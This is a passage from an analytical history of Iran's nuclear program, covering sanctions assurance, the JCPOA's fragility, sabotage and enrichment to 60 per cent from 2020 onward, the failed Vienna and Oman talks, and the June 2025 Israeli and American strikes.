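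Pauly identifies three ways to make assurance more believable and finds all three in the talks that led to the JCPOA. One is to separate demands, so that giving way on one issue ends the punishment for that issue. Samore described American sanctions as a "thicket" that had been growing since 1979. For example, Washington had cut off Iran's central bank partly over money laundering, so a deal that lifted only nuclear sanctions would have left the bank isolated. The negotiators kept the money-laundering label but unfroze the bank's foreign assets and reconnected it to the SWIFT payment network. The agreement also barred the United States from reimposing the same sanctions under another name.

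Another way to reassure a target is to control anyone who might punish it independently. Between 2010 and 2012 the Obama administration refused to sell Israel the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it needed to attack Iran, showed Israel the American plans for a strike, and sent senior visitors so often that an attack would have embarrassed both governments. Pauly argues that this also reassured Tehran, which began bargaining seriously only after the risk of a separate Israeli strike had receded. The evidence for this is thinner, because Kahl told him that the Iranians assumed Israel would never attack without American permission. If so, Tehran already had little fear of a separate strike.

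The third is to show the target that its concessions will reveal nothing new. American officials were confident that they already knew about Iran's past weapons work, so they did not insist on a confession. The archive later showed that they were mostly right, but opponents of the agreement still used its publication to justify renewed sanctions, as Iran might have feared they would use a confession.

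Maximum pressure reversed much of this. Pompeo's twelve demands again tied nuclear sanctions to missiles, prisoners and regional wars, and Bolton had publicly called for an end to the Islamic Republic a few months before he entered the White House. But the demands also raised $v$, what Iran would lose by giving way. A government willing to limit its centrifuges might still refuse to abandon its allies and its enrichment plants, even if it fully trusted the promise of sanctions relief. We cannot tell from this episode how much of Iran's refusal came from distrust and how much from the size of the demands. Iran's own history also includes a case against Pauly's theory. He concedes that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 without any American assurance.

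### Whether ratification would have changed the outcome

The United States could leave easily because the agreement rested on the president's own authority. In November 2015 the State Department wrote to Pompeo, then a congressman, that the deal was not even an executive agreement. The sanctions waivers lasted from 30 days to a year, depending on the law, so a president could end the relief just by no longer signing them.

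Obama could not have obtained a treaty, which would have required the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all were there. In September 2015, only 42 senators sided with him on the vote that decided the agreement's fate. His officials had negotiated a law that let the agreement stand unless Congress had enough votes to block it. This kept hostile legislators from stopping the deal and reassured Iran about the following year or so, but it did not bind Obama's successor. When Iran's negotiators raised this, Nephew says, the Americans replied that new presidents usually kept their predecessors' agreements and that one who didn't would face criticism.

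Ratification would have made leaving harder but would not have prevented it. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5, in August 2019. Congress did not stop either withdrawal. Repealing the sanctions laws would have removed the quickest way to restore sanctions, but American presidents can also impose sanctions by declaring an emergency, and these can apply to foreign banks.

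The need for 67 Senate votes would have made a larger difference. An agreement that could win them would have needed many Republican supporters, so a Republican president would have found it politically harder to abandon. Trump's advisers seem to have recognized this advantage, because Brian Hook, the State Department's envoy for Iran, said in September 2018 that the administration wanted its own agreement with Iran to be a treaty. But the senators whose votes would have made the agreement durable wanted terms that Iran had rejected, including tighter limits on enrichment and missiles.

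Commercial interests might have given the agreement some of the same protection. Boeing signed a contract in December 2016 to sell Iran 80 aircraft for $16.6 billion, but had delivered none when the Treasury revoked its license after the withdrawal. Most other American companies had never received permission to trade with Iran, so they lost nothing when Trump withdrew and had little reason to lobby him to stay.

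## New sabotage, 60 per cent enrichment and failed talks, 2020 to early 2025

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran the Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad. Two days later Iran announced that it would no longer observe any limits on enrichment, according to World Nuclear News' *Iranian parliament orders increase in uranium enrichment*. But Iran had been reducing its compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal about every 60 days since the previous May, and the next step was due that week. Four attacks on the program followed over the next 18 months. The table lists each attack, Iran's response and any sign that Iran had already planned that response.

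| Attack | Iran's next step | Sign of an earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2020: explosion at Natanz | 8 September 2020: announces a centrifuge hall inside a mountain | None known |
| 27 November 2020: killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | 2 December 2020: approves a law ordering 20 per cent enrichment and fewer inspections | Parliament had backed a similar bill on 3 November |
| 11 April 2021: explosion and blackout at Natanz | 13 April 2021: announces 60 per cent enrichment | Khamenei had mentioned 60 per cent in February |
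| 23 June 2021: attack at Karaj | Removes the IAEA's cameras and blocks new ones until December | Iran had withheld camera footage since February |

### The Natanz explosion and the Fakhrizadeh killing

An explosion in July 2020 wrecked a building where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. The Arms Control Association cited estimates that the damage could delay centrifuge production by two years. An unknown Iranian group claimed the attack, but most suspicion fell on Israel, whose foreign minister said its actions in Iran were "better left unsaid".

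The blast did not reach the underground halls where the older IR-1s were running. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from about 1,000 kg in February 2020 to almost 2,500 kg in November, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) put breakout time at 3.8 months in February, and an article in The National Interest (2020) put it at 3.5 months in September. The same article defended the sabotage, arguing that whoever did it probably expected Iran to rebuild underground and still thought the delay worthwhile.

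Iran rebuilt underground. Salehi, who still headed its atomic energy organization, said work had begun on a larger hall "in the heart of the mountain" near Natanz, according to Radio Farda's *Iran Building New Site 'In The Heart Of The Mountain' Near Natanz* (2020). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes a tunnel complex under Pickaxe Mountain, meant to assemble several thousand centrifuges a year. Iran had said it built Fordow because of threats to bomb Natanz. This time, an explosion led it to replace a surface building with one much harder to destroy.

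Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad Plan, was killed in an ambush east of Tehran. Iran blamed Israel, and unnamed American officials confirmed Israel's involvement to the *New York Times*, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*. Fakhrizadeh still ran a military research organization, but the United States had judged that year that Iran was not doing the key work of designing a weapon. So as far as American intelligence knew, his death did not interrupt a bomb project, though it removed the man best placed to restart one.

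Within five days of his death, Iran's parliament and the Guardian Council, the jurists and scholars who review its laws, had approved a new nuclear law. The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment* translates it. The law required Iran's atomic energy organization to produce at least 120 kg of 20 per cent uranium a year, about half the feed a plant would need for one bomb, and 500 kg of enriched uranium a month, more than four times the rate of the previous quarter. The organization also had to install 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges within three months and 1,000 of the newer IR-6s within a year. Iran had put 1,008 IR-2ms into storage under the 2015 agreement, so it could probably meet the three-month target without the building it had lost in July.

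The law also required the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol if the remaining parties did not restore Iran's oil sales and banking within two months. Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties.

Parliament had wanted most of this before Fakhrizadeh died. In July 2020 it approved a plan to stop applying the Additional Protocol, after the IAEA's board had rebuked Iran for obstructing an investigation. On 3 November it backed a first version of the bill, which already contained the 120 kg target. After the killing, lawmakers raised the bill's urgency so they could debate it almost immediately, according to Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program*. President Hassan Rouhani opposed it. *Why Are Some Iranian Parliament Members Calling for More Uranium Enrichment?* (Jafari, 2020) reports that the government's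 spokesman implied the Guardian Council would reject the bill, and that rival factions were using it to campaign for the 2021 presidential election.

The killing therefore affected when the law passed, and perhaps whether it passed, much more than what it contained. In its official explanation, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran mostly blames the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to offset the sanctions. It mentions the killing and the Natanz sabotage as further provocations, and promises to reverse its steps if the other parties lift the sanctions.

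By 12 January 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 20 per cent again, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iranian lawmakers hail AEOI's move to resume 20% uranium enrichment* (2021). Some analysts had thought Iran might never carry out the law. Khalaji (2020), in *Iran's New Nuclear Law*, called it as much theater as reality, because parliament has little say over nuclear policy and Ayatollah Ali Khamenei did not want to spoil a possible offer from Joe Biden, who had just won the American election. If Khalaji was right that Khamenei could have ignored the law, then Khamenei chose to apply it. The law also made bargaining harder for Iran's diplomats, much as Congress's sanctions laws had for Obama's, and gave them two months to win sanctions relief before inspections shrank.

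### Sixty per cent

Biden wanted to return to the 2015 agreement, and indirect talks opened in Vienna in early April 2021. On 10 April Iran started new advanced centrifuges at Natanz, and within hours the underground plant lost power, according to PBS NewsHour's *'Suspicious' blackout strikes Iran's Natanz nuclear site* (2021). A sudden loss of power can break centrifuge rotors, much as Stuxnet's speed changes did. *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage* (Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman, 2021) quoted Israeli and American intelligence officials who said that an Israeli-planned explosion had destroyed the plant's power system and that recovery could take at least nine months.

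On 13 April Abbas Araghchi, who led Iran's team in Vienna, announced that Iran would enrich to 60 per cent and add 1,000 centrifuges. Four days later IAEA inspectors confirmed that production had begun, at 55.3 per cent by Iran's measurement. Iran did this without building a new plant, by feeding uranium enriched to 5 per cent into two cascades of IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges already in the Natanz pilot plant.

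Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran steps up nuclear activity following attack on its Natanz facility* reports that Rouhani called the decision a direct response to the attack, while Araghchi said Iran needed the uranium for medical isotopes. The dates support Rouhani. But the December law had already ordered the atomic energy organization to supply any uranium the country needed above 20 per cent, and in February Khamenei had said Iran might enrich to 60 per cent. Iran Times (2021) also suspected that Iran was using the damage as an excuse to replace IR-1s with models the agreement did not allow. Most likely Iran was holding 60 per cent enrichment as a bargaining threat, and the attack prompted its leaders to carry it out.

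The sabotage temporarily reduced output. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium grew by 273 kg in the quarter that included the attack, compared with 525 kg in the quarter before. Iran lost some low-enriched uranium but gained experience in enriching uranium to a level that takes 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

Yossi Cohen, then the head of the Mossad, had said Iran must learn that "crossing lines will cost immense damage", as The Washington Institute reported. He later all but acknowledged that his agency had carried out the Natanz attacks, according to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*. The attacks did not deter Iran, which took its most serious steps after them. Israel was also not in the Vienna talks and opposed their aim, so Iran could not expect a deal there to stop the attacks. The White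 House said it had no part in the April attack, which may have been true but gave Tehran no assurance about the next one.

### How inspectors lost track

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol on 23 February 2021, as the new law required. IAEA (2021) lists the other measures affected, including early notice of new plants and the monitoring of uranium ore concentrate and centrifuge parts. The agency negotiated a stopgap that let its cameras keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only when the 2015 agreement was back in force. If the talks succeeded, inspectors could then use the recordings to fill the gap in their monitoring.

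The attack of June 2021 damaged this arrangement. It hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows, which the 2015 agreement had put under surveillance for 20 years. Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras. When it let inspectors examine them in September, the data storage unit from one was missing. Iran said that the sabotage had destroyed the records, and suggested that a foreign power had hacked the cameras for the attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general since 2019, called that idea absurd. Masterson (2022) gives this account in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, and adds that Iran agreed to new cameras only in December, when the United States was threatening to call a special meeting of the agency's board.

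Iran had restarted the workshop in August, without cameras. By mid-November it had reportedly made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges, and on 1 December a cascade of 166 IR-6s was enriching at Fordow. Grossi thought it logical to conclude that these machines came from Karaj. The gap in the record was still serious. If each advanced machine supplies about 5 SWU a year, 170 of them could turn 60 per cent uranium into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in under four weeks. An uncounted cascade of that size would fit in a small building.

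Iran then told the IAEA in January 2022 that it would move production of rotor tubes and bellows to a site in Isfahan that a European diplomat called "better protected", according to The National's *Iran stops using nuclear site after attack, says UN watchdog* (2022). The Crisis Group, which follows conflicts worldwide, reported that the Karaj machines went to Natanz, where a new workshop opened on 13 April. The IAEA had cameras there but could not see the footage.

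The sabotage at Karaj caused part of this loss directly, because the attackers damaged the cameras and gave Iran grounds to keep inspectors away. Iran chose to prolong the gap, and it also reduced access when there had been no attack. In June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared places, and Iran responded by taking down 27 cameras. From then on, even Iran had no recordings to hand over. In September 2023 Iran barred a group of the agency's most experienced inspectors, and the following year Grossi acknowledged that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge over parts of the program (Menton 2024, *What Iran Should Learn from Iraq's Escalation Playbook in the 1990s*).

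Inspectors still visited Natanz and Fordow under the basic safeguards agreement. In January 2023 they found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Fordow and an undeclared change to the cascades there. They eventually concluded that Iran had not diverted material. Safeguards at the declared plants were therefore still useful, but the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made or where they all were.

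### The Vienna talks

Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried messages between them. The negotiators divided the work into the sanctions that Washington would lift, the nuclear steps that Iran would reverse, and the order of both. By 20 June 2021, after six rounds, they had drafted much of the text. But Ebrahim Raisi, a hardliner, had just won Iran's presidential election, and Iran did not return to the talks until 29 November, when his team reopened parts of the draft.

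By early March 2022 only a few points remained unresolved. According to press reports of the draft, Iran would first stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent, release Western prisoners and regain about $7 billion frozen in South Korea. The United States would then waive its oil sanctions, and Iran would return to the 2015 limits.

Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, interrupted this stage of the talks. On 5 March its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, demanded a written guarantee that the new Western sanctions on Russia would not affect its trade with Iran. He dropped the broader demand within about ten days, so it delayed a deal but did not end the talks. The war did more harm to the talks over time. High oil prices made sanctions relief less urgent for Iran, and Russia began to shield Iran after having once pressed it to accept limits.

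The United States and Iran next disagreed about the Revolutionary Guards, which Donald Trump had put on the US list of foreign terrorist organizations in 2019. Iran wanted them removed, but Biden refused, partly because many members of Congress, including some Democrats, objected. The listing, though unrelated to centrifuges, was part of the "thicket" of sanctions that Samore had described.

Iran also wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. Biden could not give one, since he had no more hope than Obama of winning the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty. Iranian negotiators reportedly proposed instead to store Iran's advanced centrifuges in the country under seal, so that Iran could restart them if the United States withdrew. This was hard for Washington to accept because the stored machines could shorten Iran's breakout time, which was about 11.6 months under the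 2015 limits. If Iran could bring back 1,000 IR-6s at 5 SWU a year each, breakout time would fall to about five and a half months, plus the time needed to install them.

The deal was becoming less useful to the United States anyway. American officials acknowledged that restoring it would no longer bring breakout time back to a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The limit on centrifuge numbers was also due to expire in January 2026.

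The last obstacle was the IAEA's investigation of the uranium traces, which appeared to date from before 2004. Iran wanted the agency to close the file as part of the deal, as its board had done with the weapons inquiry in 2015. Grossi would not close it for political reasons alone, and Iran's explanations did not convince him.

In August 2022 the European Union circulated what it called a final text. Iran's replies reopened the disputes over the guarantee and the safeguards file, and on 1 September the State Department called Iran's latest answer "not constructive". Two weeks later Mahsa Amini, a young woman, died in the custody of the morality police. Iran violently suppressed the protests that followed, and Russia began using Iranian drones in Ukraine. After that Biden had little to gain at home from a deal that would send Iran money.

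Iran stayed in Vienna after the attack on Natanz and negotiated for another 16 months, so the evidence does not show that sabotage ended the talks. The attacks did make the old agreement harder to restore, by prompting or hastening the 60 per cent enrichment and the gap in the centrifuge record. Iran's doubts about American promises were probably more important, and later events justified them. Trump won the 2024 election and restored maximum pressure in February 2025. An agreement signed in August 2022 would have had less than two and a half years before he returned.

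### The stock of 60 per cent uranium

The next table shows the stock in the IAEA's quarterly reports, in kilograms of uranium in gas form. The third column divides it by 48.6 kg, the amount that would yield one significant quantity at weapons grade if the waste were left at 20 per cent enrichment.

| Date | Stock at 60 per cent (kg) | Bombs' worth | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 0 | 0 | 3 to 4 months |
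| November 2021 | 17.7 | 0.4 | |
| February 2022 | 33.2 | 0.7 | 1 to 3 weeks |
| February 2023 | 87.5 | 1.8 | About 12 days |
| October 2023 | 128.3 | 2.6 | |
| August 2024 | 164.7 | 3.4 | About 1 week |
| October 2024 | 182.3 | 3.8 | |
| February 2025 | 274.8 | 5.7 | |
| May 2025 | 408.6 | 8.4 | Probably less than 1 week |

The estimates come from different analysts and are not strictly comparable. For early 2022, a State Department official estimated as little as one week, while the Institute for Science and International Security estimated two to three weeks including setup, according to JNS's *Iran's nuclear breakout timelines have become dangerously short*. Colin Kahl, by then a senior Pentagon official, gave the 12-day estimate, and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the last one.

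Breakout time for one bomb hardly changed after early 2022, while the stock of 60 per cent uranium grew twelvefold. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) estimated that by August 2024 Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for nine bombs in a month. It also estimated that Iran could make enough for the first bomb in about a week with only four advanced cascades. That is plausible, because four cascades of 170 machines, each doing 5 separative work units (SWU) a year, would do the necessary 62 SWU in just under seven days.

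Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew unevenly. In June 2023 Iran cut production from about 9 kg a month to 3 kg, while it negotiated a prisoner exchange with the United States and the release of $6 billion of Iranian money held in South Korea. The exchange took place in September. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, the United States blocked Iran from using the money, and in late November production returned to 9 kg a month. Neither government acknowledged a formal bargain, so the link between the money and the production cut is inferred from the dates. Still, a limited offer of money coincided with a slowdown that sabotage had not produced.

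In November 2024 Iran offered to stop adding to its stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium, then about 185 kg, if Western governments dropped a new resolution against it at the IAEA. Britain, France, Germany and the United States thought the offer inadequate because the whole stock would stay in Iran, and the board passed the resolution. Iran then began feeding 20 per cent uranium, instead of 5 per cent, into cascades at Fordow. Its output of 60 per cent uranium rose from 6 kg a month to more than 30, according to the *Iran Nuclear Tracker February Quarterly Update* (2025) by JINSA, an American group that favors a hard line on Iran. Iran already had the cascades and the 20 per cent uranium, so outside pressure seems to have determined when it made an increase it had prepared, as with the December 2020 law.

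### Why stop at the threshold

A threshold state has the materials and skills to build a nuclear weapon but does not build one. Japan has been close to this position for decades and alarms few governments, partly because it is an American ally and the IAEA inspects its program fully. Iran had fewer inspectors and a record of secret weapons work. It said it was enriching for peaceful purposes, but none of its power reactors used 60 per cent uranium.

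Iranian leaders seem to have expected several benefits. They could stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoid the isolation, and perhaps the war, that testing a bomb might bring. They could also offer to give up the material in exchange for sanctions relief, and use the possibility of a bomb to deter attacks. Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, said in January 2024 that Iran had the ability to build a bomb but did not want one. After Israel and Iran exchanged strikes that April, an adviser to Khamenei warned that Iran would change its military doctrine if its existence were threatened.

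The strategy brought Iran less than it hoped. In Vienna the United States offered little beyond the 2015 relief, even as Iran's breakout time fell to weeks. The strategy was also flawed as a deterrent, because Iran needed about a week to make the uranium but, as Menton notes, several months to assemble a device. An enemy that saw Iran begin could attack during those months, and one that feared missing the start had a reason to attack earlier. Hiding the work would shorten the warning but increase that fear.

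Menton compares this with Iraq, which stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998, after they had dismantled most of its weapons program. Saddam Hussein assumed that Washington knew he had little left, but American leaders took his obstruction as proof that he had more. Menton argues that ambiguity would likewise bring Iran danger and little leverage. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because there was almost nothing to find in Iraq, while inspectors could still see the most alarming facts about Iran. Although more cameras would not have made 400 kg of 60 per cent uranium harmless, they would have helped to show whether Iran had more centrifuges elsewhere, which its opponents could not find out.

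*The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 Iranians were discussing more openly whether to build a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence agencies still judged that year that Iran was not building one and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the program he halted in 2003. If that judgment was wrong, governments that doubted it had perhaps a week to find out before Iran had enough uranium for a bomb.

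## The June 2025 strikes and the end of the agreement

In March 2025, Donald Trump wrote to Ayatollah Ali Khamenei to propose talks. He gave Khamenei about two months to reach a deal and threatened to bomb Iran if there was none. At the time, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in about a week, and snapback was due to lapse that October.

### The dispute over zero enrichment

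Talks opened in Muscat on 12 April, with Oman again passing messages between the two sides. Steve Witkoff, a property developer, was Trump's envoy, and Abbas Araghchi, by then foreign minister, spoke for Iran. On 14 April Witkoff suggested on television that Iran could go on enriching to 3.67 per cent, the level allowed in 2015. The next day he wrote that Iran must eliminate its enrichment program, and in May he ruled out letting Iran keep even 1 per cent of an enrichment capability. Araghchi replied that Iran would discuss limits but would not stop enriching.

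American negotiators had opened the secret Oman talks of 2012 with the same demand and dropped it eight months later. This time they only softened it. According to press reports, a written offer at the end of May proposed a regional consortium to enrich uranium, and might have let Iran enrich a little at home until the consortium was ready. Khamenei publicly rejected it on 4 June. Iran was also gaining leverage, as its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by almost half between February and May.

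After five rounds of talks the two sides had no agreement, but Oman had announced a sixth round for 15 June. The talks had lasted only two months, whereas the earlier negotiations took 16 months to get from the first Oman meeting to the interim agreement of 2013. But Washington had a reason to hurry. In 2013 Iran was a month or two from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and inspectors knew how many centrifuges it owned. By 2025 Iran was closer to having that much uranium, and inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges it owned.

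### The board's finding and the plant at Isfahan

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, for the first time in almost 20 years. Diplomats told AFP that the vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, and that Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed the motion (*UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025).

The finding mostly concerned old events. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), cites the agency's conclusion that Iran had used three undeclared sites in a structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. Iran kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment from that program at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018, then moved the items to an unknown place. Inspectors could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stock or still had it hidden.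 The board did not claim that Iran was building a bomb. It put off its formal report to the Security Council and endorsed Iran's talks with the United States, so the resolution could have served as pressure for a deal.

Iran answered the same day. It told the IAEA it would replace the IR-1s in six cascades at Fordow with IR-6s, which enrich uranium about five times as fast. It also announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and said inspectors could examine the design papers there. The agency arranged to visit on 13 June but cancelled when Israel attacked that morning. A year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

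Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024 and had first planned it for April. The board's vote therefore did not cause the attack, though it helped Israel justify it. Israeli officials also said that Iran was secretly working on weapon components, but American intelligence agencies had not concluded that Iran was building a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iran's strategy from 2023 to 2025, takes a middle position, arguing that Iran quietly advanced some weapons-related work in 2024 to move closer to a bomb without rushing to build one.

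### Twelve days of war

Israeli aircraft and drones struck Natanz, Isfahan, air defenses and missile launchers, and killed several of Iran's top commanders. Israel's ambassador to France later said the attacks had also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, more than three times the number who died between 2010 and 2012. One was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived the bomb on his car in 2010.

Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and called off the talks due two days later, as Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reported. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that the United States had taken no part. Trump claimed in November that he had been very much in charge of the Israeli attack. Either way, Israel had attacked Iran between two rounds of Iran's negotiations with the United States, the country best able to restrain Israel. Between 2010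 and 2012 the Obama administration had worked to prevent such an attack.

Israel had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow, which lie under some 80 meters of rock and soil. The United States had the GBU-57, which weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes) and can burrow through about 60 meters of earth before it explodes. On 22 June seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 of them, 12 on Fordow and two on Natanz. The Pentagon said the crews sent successive bombs down Fordow's ventilation shafts, each going deeper than the last. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told senators that the tunnels there were too deep even for the GBU-57.

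Iran retaliated the next day by firing about 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, after warning that they were coming. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

### What each damage assessment could see

Trump said at once that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. Within two days a preliminary report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, had leaked. Seven people briefed on it told CNN that the strikes had not destroyed the core of the program. The agency thought the damage was mostly to structures above ground, according to Flaherty and Martinez (2025), in *Early US intel report finds US strikes set back Iran's nuclear program*. On 2 July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated a much longer delay, of up to two years, but offered no evidence, according to The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025).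 The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects several of the official claims. Grajewski (2025), in *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran*, examined satellite pictures of the three sites for the Carnegie Endowment.

| Who | Date | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 24 June (leak) | Less than six months' delay | US Central Command's first damage assessment |
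| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Delay of "many years" | Unpublished |
| Grajewski | 26 June | Several years to rebuild carefully, perhaps months for a rushed weapon | Satellite images and public reports |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | 29 June | A few cascades enriching again within months | Satellite images and inspectors' knowledge of the plants |
| Pentagon | 2 July | One to two years' delay, "probably closer to two" | Unpublished intelligence |

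None of these people had been inside the halls since the bombing. Satellite pictures showed six craters on the ridge above Fordow and two holes above the underground plant at Natanz, but not the machines below. The IAEA had the same pictures, but its inspectors had also been in Fordow on 10 June and in the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June, so they knew what stood where. Grossi expected very significant damage at Fordow because centrifuges are sensitive to vibration. Grajewski estimates that the sudden loss of power had probably wrecked some 15,000 machines at Natanz before the American bombs fell. The leaked claim that the damage was mostly above ground therefore seems to understate the damage to the centrifuges, even if the halls survived. The Pentagon had ten more days of intelligence but also an interest in supporting the president. Its figure may be right, but outsiders can't check it.

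The estimates also measured different things. Iran might need two years to replace the 125 cascades it had before the war, but only a few months to get one running. A single cascade of 170 IR-6s could turn 60 per cent uranium into material for one bomb in about four weeks. It could process the whole 60 per cent stock, enough for nine bombs, in about eight months, with less than 1 per cent of the machines Iran had been operating. The delay in rebuilding Natanz therefore matters a great deal for a large program, but much less for a state that wants a few bombs and still has its 60 per cent uranium.

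The strikes probably did more lasting harm at Isfahan, where they wrecked the plant that made uranium hexafluoride and a workshop for turning uranium into metal. Iran could manage for some time without new hexafluoride, because it already had about 6,000 kg of uranium in that form, enriched to up to 5 per cent, which was enough for roughly ten more bombs. But a bomb core has to be metal. Grajewski calls the chemistry of converting uranium to metal relatively simple and thinks Iran could rebuild this step while it restored enrichment.

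### How 440.9 kg of uranium became untraceable

The figure of 440.9 kg is partly an estimate. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the IAEA calculated the other 8 kg, about a week's output at the previous month's rate, from how the plants had been running. The agency's yardstick gives ten bombs when applied to the stock's uranium-235 content alone. The figure of nine above is lower because it allows for the uranium-235 that stays behind in the waste.

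On 13 June Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi answered that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded plant. Iran declared none, and from 13 June inspectors could not check whether it had made any. Seals and cameras could not show this either, because Iran had removed much of the monitoring equipment by 2022 and the rest was in places inspectors could not enter.

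The material is small enough to move easily. In 2026 Grossi spoke of 18 blue containers at Isfahan, which officials believed held about 200 kg, according to DW (2026). At that rate the whole stock would fill about 40 containers. Satellite images can show trucks at a tunnel entrance but not what they carry. Trucks and bulldozers appeared at Fordow on 19 and 20 June. Analysts thought they were bringing earth to seal the entrances, but some of the vehicles were never identified.

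Most of the enriched uranium probably stayed where it was. In November the IAEA still thought that Iran had not moved the stocks away from their sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). In March 2026 Grossi said that almost half of the 60 per cent uranium had been in the Isfahan tunnels and was probably still there (Crellin, 2026). But safeguards depend on measurement, and the IAEA's check was overdue by the middle of July, because the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Iran could also have had uncounted centrifuges, because the agency had lost track of them in 2021. Each gap made the other more dangerous, since uncounted centrifuges are little use without enriched uranium to feed them, and the uranium is much less alarming if every centrifuge is under observation.

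### Did the strikes make a bomb less likely?

Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, argued for the American strikes in *Inside Trump's Strike on Iran's Nuclear Program*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She wrote that once Israel had attacked, the worst outcome was a half-destroyed program and an Iranian rush to build a weapon. She also thought that Iran's leaders cared most about survival and backed down before overwhelming force, as in 2003, when Iran paused its weapons work after the invasion of Iraq. She expected Iran's retaliation to be limited, as it was when it came in Qatar. But she also wanted Trump to disavow regime change and welcome negotiations, so her argument relied on assurance as well as force. Eight months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

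Just Security's article, written after the Israeli attack and before the American one, argues that bombing cannot remove what Iranian engineers know and that it strengthens Iranians who say only a bomb would have prevented the attack. Grajewski saw signs of the second effect within days, as officials and legislators discussed weapons more openly and more of Iran's elite considered stopping at the threshold of building one a miscalculation.

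*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* tests that strategy against a theory by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who argues that the ability to build a bomb can deter attack if a state can produce the material, has a great deal at stake and is not unambiguously seeking weapons. Iran arguably met all three conditions, and its enemies attacked anyway. One reason may be a problem identified by the political scientist Tristan Volpe. A state very close to a bomb can easily threaten to build one but struggles to convince others that it will refrain if left alone. Iran thus faced a version of the assurance dilemma. The study finds that its leaders recognized the danger during 2024 and stopped using the program as a threat, but too late to protect it.

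Iranians could conclude from this that they should have built a bomb, or that they should never have come so close to one. The closest evidence on which lesson a state draws comes from Iraq, where Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on Iraqi documents and interviews, found that Iraq had no organized weapons program before the raid, and that the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical path. Despite great waste, Iraq was close to a weapons capability by 1991, when war and then inspections ended the effort. Syria's case was different. Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007, and civil war distracted the government a few years later, as the former Pentagon official Mara Karlin pointed out in a Brookings podcast, *How do we know if US strikes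 on Iran's nuclear facilities were successful?* (Karlin and Dews, 2025).

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), studied a wider range of attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War. They found that some had delayed the target's program, but cautioned against assuming that an attack on Iran would be as effective. Their finding is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's, because an attack can delay a bomb and also make a government more determined to build one.

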